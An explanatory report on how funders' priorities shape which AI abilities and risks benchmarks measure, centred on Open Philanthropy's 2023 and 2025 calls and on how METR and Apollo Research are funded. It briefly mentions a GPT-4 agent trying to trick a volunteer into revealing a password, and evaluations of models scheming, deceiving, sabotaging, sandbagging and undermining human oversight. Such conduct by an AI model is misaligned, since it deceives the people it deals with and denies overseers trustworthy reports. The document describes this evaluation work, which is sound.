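# How Funder Priorities Determine Which AI Abilities and Risks Get Measured

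## How a benchmark gets paid for, and how money can steer it

An AI evaluation is any systematic test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes. The best-known kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare different systems. Developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models, quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and regulators have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

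Tests cost money, and whoever pays usually has a question in mind. Existing tests cover abilities, risks, languages and users unevenly. Mathematics, programming and catastrophic risks have plenty of tests, while most of the world's languages, the slow effects of AI on society and the everyday mistakes that ordinary users run into have few. Funders' interests probably explain some of this imbalance, but much of it might have arisen no matter who paid.

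### The parts of a benchmark and their price

Eriksson and colleagues describe a benchmark as a combination of datasets, tasks and metrics. A test dataset contains items that each pair an input with the desired output, or reference answer. The task is the general problem the items represent, such as answering medical questions. The metric is the rule for turning a system's outputs into a measure of success, usually a single number.

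Some benchmarks can be built mostly from existing material. The MATH dataset, which Aspen Digital uses as an example in its 2025 primer *Benchmarks 101*, consists of problems and answers from old high-school competitions. Tests of professional work have much less to draw on. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of work tasks from 44 occupations, and *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that the human labour behind it cost $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, or roughly 12,000 hours in all, at the average wage for each occupation. The paper presents this rough figure with low-to-medium confidence and as a likely lower bound. The same researchers generated items for 43 occupations by machine for under $1,000, though they acknowledge that GDPval's data may still be better.

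Expert time also goes into measuring human performance for comparison. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, compares them with 24 people who have research experience in the relevant subjects. At least two people attempted each task, and the project paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Spending too little on checking can leave errors in a benchmark. Researchers found that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular collection of graduate-level questions, had wrong or unsupportable answers, which Aspen Digital attributes to the reviewing process.

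Scoring costs almost nothing when a program can compare an answer with a key or run a piece of code. When the output is a piece of research, somebody has to write a marking scheme. PaperBench, in which an AI system tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has a scheme with 8,316 criteria, which a language model applies. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, puts the cost of that marking at $66 a paper with a small model as judge and about $830 with a larger one.

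Then comes the bill for running the system under test. An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, can use up a great deal of paid computing on a single task. The EvalEval article lists these prices, among others:

| Benchmark | What one run involves | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent handles a set of airline customer-service tasks | $0.31–$180 |
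| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent attempts 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent works through a set of general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 papers | about $9,500 |

The spread within a row comes from the choice of model, the software around it and the amount of text it may generate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for putting one agent through eight such benchmarks once. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to get statistically credible results would raise that to about $320,000. Researchers have found ways to cut the computing for older question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold while keeping nearly the same ranking, but for agent benchmarks the reduction is only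 about 3.5-fold.

A benchmark also becomes less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write an item's power to tell good systems apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current models, and z is the degree to which the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. As c rises, easy items stop distinguishing between systems and someone has to write harder ones. Few people can, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply. They also argue that private producers will spend too little on upkeep, because a valid benchmark is worth V to society but its producer captures only a fraction α of V. This conclusion follows almost directly from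 the assumption about α, so the model explains how underinvestment could arise but does not measure it.

Benchmarks vary in quality even when new. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports scores for 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. Most did best on design and worst on implementation.

### Four kinds of funder

Safety philanthropies are foundations and donors that give money to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They most want to know whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance through a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, or by escaping its operators' control. Tests of everyday tasks, such as summarising a tenancy agreement, don't show this.

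Developers run benchmarks throughout training because a score is an easy way to check whether the last change helped. They also advertise with the results, and Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks began in industry and centre on tasks with a high economic reward. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that some developers have also tied release decisions to thresholds of dangerous capability. Those developers therefore have to test for those capabilities.

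Public and academic grants come from governments, research councils and universities. A research council may largely let applicants choose their own questions. A government testing institute has a narrower brief, often related to security, and can use classified information that no university could.

Commercial buyers want to know whether a product will work for their particular task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sift job applications. The firm would need different metrics for the same system depending on whether it cares most about missing no strong candidates or about letting few weak ones through.

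One organization often pays for a benchmark that another builds. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test: a government institute can build it alone, build it with hired experts, give outsiders a grant to build it, or leave the work to an AI company. Grants to outsiders can come from public bodies, foundations or AI companies.

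People who only use AI systems, or who are harmed by the systems' mistakes, rarely fund benchmarks. By Esposito and Zhang's reasoning, we should expect too few tests that serve these people, because the benefit of a good test is spread across everyone and no single user gains enough to pay for one.

### Where money can act

A funder first steers research by setting eligibility rules in a request for proposals, a public call that lists what work it will and will not pay for. If the call excludes work on everyday AI mistakes, reviewers don't have to reject proposals on that topic, and researchers who need a grant will write proposals that fit the call.

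In first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, while in third-party evaluation someone else does. A third-party evaluator may still depend on the developer for future contracts, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that this dependence could push evaluators towards favourable assessments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes requiring companies to fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator or otherwise influence the outcome.

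A public body's mandate, the instruction from ministers or legislators about what to test, plays the same role as a funding call. It can also influence testing well beyond the body itself. Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to publish which evaluations they expect, because they think private funding would follow. They add in a footnote that overconfident, specific expectations could discourage outsiders from trying anything else.

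Once a benchmark exists, someone has to run it on each new model, and that makes control of computing and model access as important as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates "design authority", the power to decide what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", control of the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators with design authority but not infrastructure authority achieved at most partial independence. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The paper counts a philanthropic grant as money under the evaluator's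 own control, so any influence the funder had before the award can appear only as outside involvement in choosing the tasks.

Publication is the last point at which money can steer a benchmark. Developers report their tests mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and have wide discretion over what goes in. Drug trials illustrate the risk of such discretion. Seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published, according to the public-health researcher Lisa Bero's summary of the evidence at a National Academies workshop, recorded in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

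### Changing the answer and changing the question

Unpublished trials are an example of the better-known of two sponsorship effects, in which the funder's interest shifts the result. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2018) drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. (The National Academies' record gives the first figure as "about 30 times more likely", evidently a slip for 30%.) On the usual checks of randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, the sponsored studies did not differ from the others, and their blinding was if anything better.

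The other effect is on the choice of research question rather than on each study's result. In 2018, Alice Fabbri, Bero and colleagues published a scoping review of the evidence for it in the *American Journal of Public Health*. A scoping review maps the existing research on a subject without pooling it into one estimate. The team searched three databases, up to September 2017, for empirical studies, in any field, of how corporate sponsorship affects research agendas. They excluded studies that dealt only with later steps such as methods or results. Thirty-six articles qualified.

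Nineteen of these articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured products, processes and activities that somebody could sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives the example of food companies, which typically fund research on single nutrients that a manufacturer can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets. Seven more articles drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which showed that companies deliberately set research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from litigation. The last ten reported surveys and interviews in which researchers linked industry money to a shift towards applied, commercial work. The researchers disagreed about whether industry should have a say in the agenda, and those who accepted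 industry money tended to think it should.

Five cigarette companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, but none of its many peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. Its grantees studied questions such as whether gases from carpets are harmful and whether office plants improve the air. *The Science for Profit Model* describes the general tactic of funding research that can be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees a "safe" outcome for the company. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% looked at highly processed food.

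The nineteen comparisons each cover a single point in time, so they show that sponsors and topics go together but not what researchers would have studied otherwise. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether commercial money has skewed university research much. The internal documents are much stronger evidence because they record intentions, but many became public only through lawsuits, and researchers studying AI funding have little like them so far.

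The parallel with AI is also imperfect. Unlike a cigarette company, a foundation that worries about engineered pathogens has no product to protect, and it may be asking the right question. Its money can still shift the balance of what researchers study, since that requires only a funder with a question and researchers with no other source of income.

### Other reasons why tests cluster

NAAIMES warns that a decision to automate grading can create "selection pressure" towards whatever a machine can readily mark, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted to know. Its guidance covers only automated tests, because new evaluators will probably run those first, and leaves out studies of how models tend to behave and how much they help real people. On this account, even a funder with no interest in programming would end up paying for many programming tests, because they are easy to mark automatically.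 Funders can also pay for detailed marking schemes, such as the 8,316 criteria in PaperBench, so an ability that is called too hard to score sometimes only lacks the funding for a marking scheme.

Some data are easier to get than others. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. Reusing existing data is cheap, but there isn't much to reuse in a language with little digital text.

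Researchers also follow prestige. A few elite institutions introduced the dominant benchmarks, and most research communities have converged on fewer and fewer of them. Building datasets carries low status, and academics who want a paper accepted have good reason to report scores on benchmarks that reviewers already recognise, whoever pays their salary.

Or a funder may put most of its budget into one risk because that risk really is more urgent. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that where serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. But urgent needs do not always lead to tests. When researchers compared what doctors said they needed from AI with the available clinical benchmarks, they found none for the tasks doctors requested most urgently.

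Benchmarks can also influence funding. Aspen Digital gives the example of a benchmark for predicting protein structure, which medical researchers created and which inspired AlphaFold, the AI system that transformed the field. Dave and colleagues describe a loop in which investors, governments and foundations fund developers with high scores, which makes scoring well on the same benchmarks even more valuable. They explore this loop in a computer simulation meant to generate hypotheses, so it shows only that such a loop is plausible.

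### Evidence that can separate the explanations

The text of a funder's call for proposals is the most direct evidence of its influence on which tests get built. If the call excludes a kind of test, difficulty of scoring cannot be the whole reason its grantees built none. The call may also give the reason for the exclusion, which is sometimes that such tests are hard to score. In that case, both the exclusion and the difficulty help explain why none were built. The call cannot show whether anyone would have proposed the excluded work.

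Comparing calls for proposals that one funder issues at the same time is somewhat like running an experiment. The staff and the state of the technology are much the same, so if the funder requests different things in two calls and gets correspondingly different tests, general trends in the field are unlikely to explain the difference. Different researchers may have answered each call, which weakens the comparison a little.

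When a public institute's mandate changes, researchers can compare the tests it published before and after. If the tests change soon afterwards, ease of scoring can't explain the change, because it has stayed the same. But the models have changed, and the danger may have too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new mandate was the cause.

Interviews can reveal motives that no document records. Bero and colleagues questioned academics who had led drug trials. The papers on these trials stated that the sponsor had no role in design or conduct, but 92% of the academics said the sponsor had taken part in the design. But researchers may not notice an influence that has shaped their whole field, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* raises this objection to most earlier studies of university agendas.

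Counts of existing tests show what is covered, but alone they say little about why, because every explanation here predicts many tests of mathematics and code. The counts are more useful when broken down by funder, as in the nineteen studies of research topics, or when used to examine subjects on which the explanations disagree. Finding few tests of a subject that is easy to score counts against the scoring explanation, while finding many tests of a subject that is hard to score suggests that somebody wanted the answer enough to pay for it.

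## Safety philanthropy: Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for tests of AI agents

On 10 November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, issued two requests for proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw its grants for research into the risks of AI, announced them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). One offered money for benchmarks of agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The other offered money for almost any other study of how LLMs would soon affect the world. This section calls them the benchmark call and the impacts call.

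Open Philanthropy closed the impacts call in May 2024, after granting $2 million, and the benchmark call in July 2024, after granting $25 million. Cotra drafted most of both texts, which began as a single document, so they are well suited to comparison.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know

In 2023 some experts expected LLM agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected LLMs to have modest effects on a few sectors. Open Philanthropy thought existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement, because almost none tested the difficult, open-ended tasks that make up most professional work. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who worried about AI catastrophe and experts who doubted it made the same predictions about scores on MATH and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, so the scores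 could not show which group was right.

Open Philanthropy therefore asked for benchmarks that would help people judge whether and when AI agents could do any of three things. The first was to replace or outperform humans in professions that account for a large share of the labour market. The second was to cause large-scale destruction if they aimed to, by stealing or destroying billions of dollars in value, killing thousands of people, or developing and spreading weapons such as engineered pathogens. The third was to speed up technological research enormously, especially AI research, by automating steps that had been bottlenecks.

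Staff judged proposals on what they called the "three Cs". One was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how closely a measurement matches the quality it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy's example was an interview about well-being, in which people may say they are satisfied because that is the acceptable answer. For agents, the quality to be measured was how much impact they would soon have on the world. The funder therefore favoured tasks from real professions and held games to a higher bar, since an AI sceptic and an AI enthusiast would draw quite different conclusions from an agent's strength at chess.

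The second C stood for consequential tasks. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers of all persuasions to agree that an agent able to do the hardest ones would have a massive economic effect or pose massive risks. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars. Open Philanthropy would accept a less demanding test, with at least one task that takes a typical expert a few hours or more, in a profession that is "relatively widely-held and lucrative".

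The third was a continuous scale, on which scores should climb gradually as agents improve. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%, which gives little warning. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to prevent such jumps but suggested partial credit. In one earlier test, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched its target and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake web page looked unconvincing. A pass-or-fail mark would show only that it failed. Graders could instead ask experts how close the agent came, count how often a human had to help, or start the agent partway through the task and see whether it could finish.

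Open Philanthropy accepted benchmarks with these qualities even if they cost thousands of dollars to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs, or contained only ten or twenty tasks. A funder that simply preferred tests a program can grade would have asked for the opposite.

Short task lists are a poor measure of everyday reliability. An agent that fails one request in fifty has about a two-in-three chance (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) of completing twenty independent tasks without a mistake, and it would then score the same as an agent that never fails. This limitation is tolerable when the goal is to learn whether an agent can do something difficult at all, which was Open Philanthropy's goal.

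### What applicants could not propose

A project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal by acting on an environment, such as a computer or the web, along with results for at least one agent. Open Philanthropy listed six kinds of project that did not qualify:

- better designs for agents, when existing benchmarks would serve as the check;
- tests in which a bare language model answers a prompt with text, such as MMLU, MATH or LegalBench;
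- tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including requests with "jailbreaks", tricks that get round a model's safeguards;
- tests of alignment, values, ethics or fairness, such as ETHICS or StereoSet;
- applications of LLMs to beneficial uses, such as tools for people in poorer countries, aids for doctors and therapists, or better translation services for low-resource languages;
- broader studies or forecasts of real-world impact, such as randomised trials and surveys of experts.

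In mentioning low-resource languages, Open Philanthropy was declining to fund better translation services, just as it declined to fund therapists' tools. It did not rule out measuring how well AI works in those languages. A benchmark in which an agent does an accountant's work in Swahili would have met the eligibility rules. A plain translation test would have been ineligible for the same reason as MMLU, because the model only returns text and takes no actions. The call did not encourage researchers who work on these languages, but it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy considered and rejected tests in those languages.

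Open Philanthropy left out refusal tests because it wanted to know how competently agents perform when they don't refuse. It found it plausible that vulnerability to tricks is holding back commercial use, which would make resistance to tricks part of an agent's real-world ability, but it still excluded tests of that resistance. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides from a webinar for applicants, put jailbreak and misalignment tests out of scope for both the agent call and the impacts call.

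The call's exclusions did not make the excluded tests rare. ETHICS and StereoSet already existed, and other researchers released HarmBench, a refusal test, in February 2024, while the call was still open. In its webinar slides, Open Philanthropy justified the focus on agents partly by saying that evaluators had neglected them. That is a convincing reason to exclude question-and-answer tests, which had plenty of other backers. It is a weaker reason to exclude studies of what happens when people use AI in their work, which Open Philanthropy sent to its other call.

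### Why the impacts call paid out so little

The impacts call, Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, first suggested randomised trials of whether LLMs make people more productive. It cited two examples. In a GitHub study, programmers with an AI assistant took about one hour to write a small web server, while those without one took about two. In a Harvard Business School study, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but did some worse. Applicants could also propose polls of random samples of the public, interviews with people who put agents to work in companies, collections of thousands of case studies from sites such as Reddit, or expert forecasts. The horizon was the next few years, so slower effects on society fell outside both calls.

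Of every $27 that the two calls awarded, $2 went to work of this kind, including a panel of experts who would forecast the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy's instructions to applicants partly explain the small share. Anyone whose idea suited the benchmark call was to apply there. The funder expected impact proposals to vary more in how well they advanced its priorities, and it warned that it was more likely to reject them and might take longer over the ones it funded. In its webinar slides, it titled the impacts call "Everything else" and explained that it preferred agent benchmarks because autonomous action underlies most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy wrote its warning before anyone had applied, so the preference can't have been a reaction to weak proposals.

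The impacts call also closed twelve weeks earlier, which explains little of the difference in funding. Averaged over the weeks each was open, the benchmark call awarded about $680,000 a week and the impacts call about $80,000.

The supply of good proposals may well have differed too. The benchmark call described in detail what to build and named examples, and computer scientists already knew how to write a benchmark paper. A workplace trial needs participants, a willing employer and often an economist, who may never have looked at an AI safety funder's website. Impact studies may also have cost less than benchmarks, in which case the totals exaggerate the gap in the number of studies. Counts of applications and rejections would show how much supply mattered, but the closing notices include only the totals. In any case, the funder influenced the supply, since telling researchers that rejection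 was likely gave them a reason not to apply.

A shortage of staff probably also played a part. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving employee, argues that most of the philanthropic money ready for AI safety is waiting on a tiny number of people who can find and vet projects. If such people were as scarce in 2024, the broad call, with its many rejections and slow investigations, was the obvious one to close, even for a funder that valued both calls equally. But a funder short of staff still has to choose what to drop, and Open Philanthropy dropped the studies of people using AI.

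### Where the benchmark money went

Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, publish a short page on each grant. A typical page, Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, lists $2,937,000 for a test of agents' cybersecurity skills led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, and attributes the grant to the benchmark call. Thirteen grants attributed to the call add up to $15.9 million, a little under two-thirds of the announced total. The other grants could change the proportions, but probably not the overall pattern.

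Grants for hacking tests account for $6.1 million of this. Besides its grant to Stanford, Open Philanthropy paid $2,077,350 for New York University's LLM cybersecurity benchmark and $800,000 for the University of Illinois Foundation's LLM hacking benchmarks. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project, received a further $265,000 for hacking benchmarks in April 2025, nine months after the call closed.

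Grants for tests of scientific research total about $7 million. The largest grant, $2,946,250, went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit trying to build semi-autonomous AI scientists, for benchmarks of biology research. The Center for Open Science received $1,700,000 to test how well LLMs evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Three grants concerned research on AI itself: $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group in August 2024, $397,350 to Matthew Kenney for the same stated purpose, and $863,143 for Princeton University's AI R&D benchmark under Arvind Narayanan. Longterm Wiki, a database that copies grant records, lists another $880,000 for a Stanford test of how well agents generate ideas for machine-learning research.

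Tests of ordinary professional work received $2.9 million, less than a fifth of the total for the thirteen grants. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark and UC Berkeley $739,866 for another. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 to test agents on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants, and Cambridge in America received $517,693 for a test of data science. All four grants are for work done at computers, and none covers nursing, teaching or retail, which employ far more people than data science. The webinar slides had suggested medical tasks, including diagnoses that take several days, but none of the thirteen grants is for medicine.

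This is evidence that the funder's priorities were not the only influence on what got measured. Open Philanthropy had asked about professions with a large share of the labour market and had offered to pay for human graders. The money for professional work still went to fields where a program can host the task and, in many cases, check the answer. Perhaps Open Philanthropy chose those proposals from a more varied set. But it had explicitly waived any requirement that scoring be cheap, so it seems more likely that researchers proposed what was convenient to build. Nobody can tell whether the funder's priorities or researchers' convenience explains the work on hacking and AI research, because both subjects were high on the funder's list and are easy to test on a computer.

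The benchmarks that came out of the grants are harder to identify, because the grant pages give a purpose and a sum but usually don't name the product. Coefficient Giving has named two. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges co-written by Liang, who led the Stanford grant. LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, tests skills such as designing laboratory protocols and reading tables and figures. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, used both benchmarks to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks, also lists Anthropic as a user of Cybench. According to Coefficient Giving, evaluators have used other tasks from the call privately.

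So within about a year of the call, two governments were checking new models with tests that a foundation had chosen to fund. LAB-Bench also shows that a funded test can use a convenient format even when the funder doesn't require one. Its questions are multiple-choice, a format close to what the call ruled out, although Open Philanthropy allowed such tasks if an agent attempted them.

Open Philanthropy's Princeton software grant backed a team that already had a successful benchmark. The Princeton group released SWE-bench, the best-known test of software engineering, in October 2023, and Good Ventures dates the grant to May 2024.

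### Would the benchmarks speed up AI?

Some people who share the funder's worries objected to the call. A benchmark may attract investors by showing what agents can do, and the tasks agents still fail give developers a target. If AI is becoming powerful faster than anyone can make it safe, a safety funder could do harm by paying for such benchmarks.

In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), Cotra expected the funded work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought two benefits outweighed the harm. Better measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would allow precautions that tighten when a model crosses a capability threshold.

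Cotra also worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of many people can launch a project alone, the most optimistic of them will go ahead, so harmful projects happen too often. Before launching, Cotra therefore polled 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who answered, 11 were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn.

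The poll is decent evidence that most people in Cotra's own field would not have stopped the calls, but weaker evidence that the calls did more good than harm. Seventeen people didn't reply, and the respondents included Cotra's husband Paul Christiano and colleagues from Open Philanthropy. The main question also excluded opportunity cost, meaning whatever else the money and staff time could have achieved, which is central to the question of which tests get built. One firmly positive respondent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%.

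Other respondents had conditions or doubts. Oliver Habryka leaned positive if the money went to training runs under about $1 million, and not to something like a $5 million run that trained models to act in many game environments. Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good. He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do after a test found dangerous capabilities. This second concern applies even if the tests don't accelerate AI development, because an accurate measurement is of little use if nobody will act on it.

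Open Philanthropy's call barred projects whose main aim was a better agent, though it allowed improvements made while establishing baseline results. According to the webinar slides, grantees could also reduce some risks by keeping a benchmark private. Critics later pointed out that some grantees build agents anyway. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded All Hands AI, which develops an open-source coding agent.

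How much the grants sped up AI development depends on which tests developers would have used without them. Companies that sell coding tools already had SWE-bench and a commercial reason to build more tests like it, so another software benchmark funded by a philanthropist probably did little to speed them up or to give the public information it wouldn't have had anyway. Tests of hacking and biology are more promising to fund on both counts. Developers had less commercial reason to write them, so the grants are more likely to have produced information that would otherwise not exist, and high scores on them are less useful in advertising. In the poll, Jonathan Uesato similarly expressed more confidence in tests of dangerous capabilities than in tests of general real-world ability, partly because they do less to advance AI overall.

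### The 2025 call and what followed

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) issued a successor call in February 2025, partly because the earlier benchmarks were becoming less useful. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of the five LAB-Bench categories it was tested on. Cybench measured only a precursor to the hacking skills that most worried the funder, and did not test whether an agent could discover the kind of unknown software flaw that elite attackers exploit.

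Applicants for benchmark funding now had to show that their tasks were directly relevant to a global catastrophic risk, meaning one that could threaten billions of lives. The call named four capabilities: automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight (such as by scheming or persuasion), and carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish. Applicants who wanted to test another capability had to explain specifically why a catastrophe would require it. The funder had dropped its 2023 interest in professions with a large share of the labour market, and a benchmark of accountants' web-based work would have been hard to justify. The funder now preferred tests of cyberattack to tests of general coding.

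The funder also asked for harder tasks in 2025. In 2023, the most difficult tasks only had to take a typical expert a few hours. In 2025, the funder expected to need tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, compared with $300,000 to $3 million before.

Two other parts of the 2025 call were less restrictive. One funded the science of evaluation, including studies of capabilities that were not dangerous, as long as the lessons could apply to dangerous ones. It covered bounties for getting higher scores from a model than its developer had reported, and randomised trials of how much AI helps novices, which the 2023 benchmark call had excluded. The other funded ways to give outside evaluators access to models without compromising security.

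Software work was as easy to score in 2025 as in 2023, so ease of scoring can't explain why the funder lost interest in general professional work. Progress in AI can partly explain it. When agents were new, a test of office work gave useful evidence of how capable they might become, but by 2025 the funder could reasonably think it needed to test dangerous abilities directly.

After this call closed, researchers could still apply to Coefficient Giving's general AI governance programme, *Request for Proposals*, which listed model evaluations among its subjects. Like this call, it excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving closed the programme on 25 January 2026 so that more of its staff could look for gaps themselves. A month later it announced that it was winding down its separate Forecasting Fund, although expert forecasting had been one of the subjects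 of the 2023 impacts call.

Funding has grown even though the open calls have closed. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Much of this goes to organisations it already knows. It renewed its support for Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, with $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking. Longterm Wiki also lists a $10 million gift to the research organisation RAND in September 2025 to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

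Proactive grants can be quicker and better aimed than an open competition, but they make a funder's influence on coverage harder to study because there is no list of exclusions. Coefficient Giving still publishes some of its funding priorities. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety initiatives. The accompanying page, *Build something important*, lists ideas for reducing potentially catastrophic risks, each backed by a grantmaker who wants to fund a solution.

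A different programme at the same funder has come closer to funding the work that the impacts call left undone. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call on global health and well-being in an era of powerful AI, open until 21 August 2026. It offered $10–30 million for research, policy work and other efforts to make AI improve people's lives, especially in low- and middle-income countries, but did not fund the building of new AI tools. Even the low end is five times what the impacts call paid out, though only part of the money is for research. Epoch AI's renewal alone is more than twice the high end.

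## Independent evaluators: who pays them and which risks they test

Philanthropic money also supports organisations that test new models as developers build and release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes only a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. METR and Apollo Research both look for signs that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they have made opposite choices about taking money from the companies they test.

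### What METR and Apollo Research test, and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has mostly measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research. More recently, it has also examined whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone would notice if they did.

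METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR promised to spend the money on testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while parallel work at RAND would concentrate on misuse. METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its donors, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022.

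METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Its rule on employees used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, once wrote that it would accept their donations if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of its funding. AI companies do give METR a large amount of free model use, which is a valuable subsidy because testing one agent can cost thousands of dollars.

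Apollo Research began in 2023 and received an early grant from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). It mainly tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models between August 2024 and July 2026, with 12 of OpenAI's models, 3 of Anthropic's and 1 of Meta's. Most of these assessments test for deception, sabotage or "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

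Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, and under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

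In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because demand for its evaluations was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research and governance work. Apollo also builds software for monitoring AI agents and is first seeking customers at the forefront of building or using them. If a developer buys that software, Apollo will be both its supplier and its evaluator. As a safeguard, Apollo has reserved board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo.

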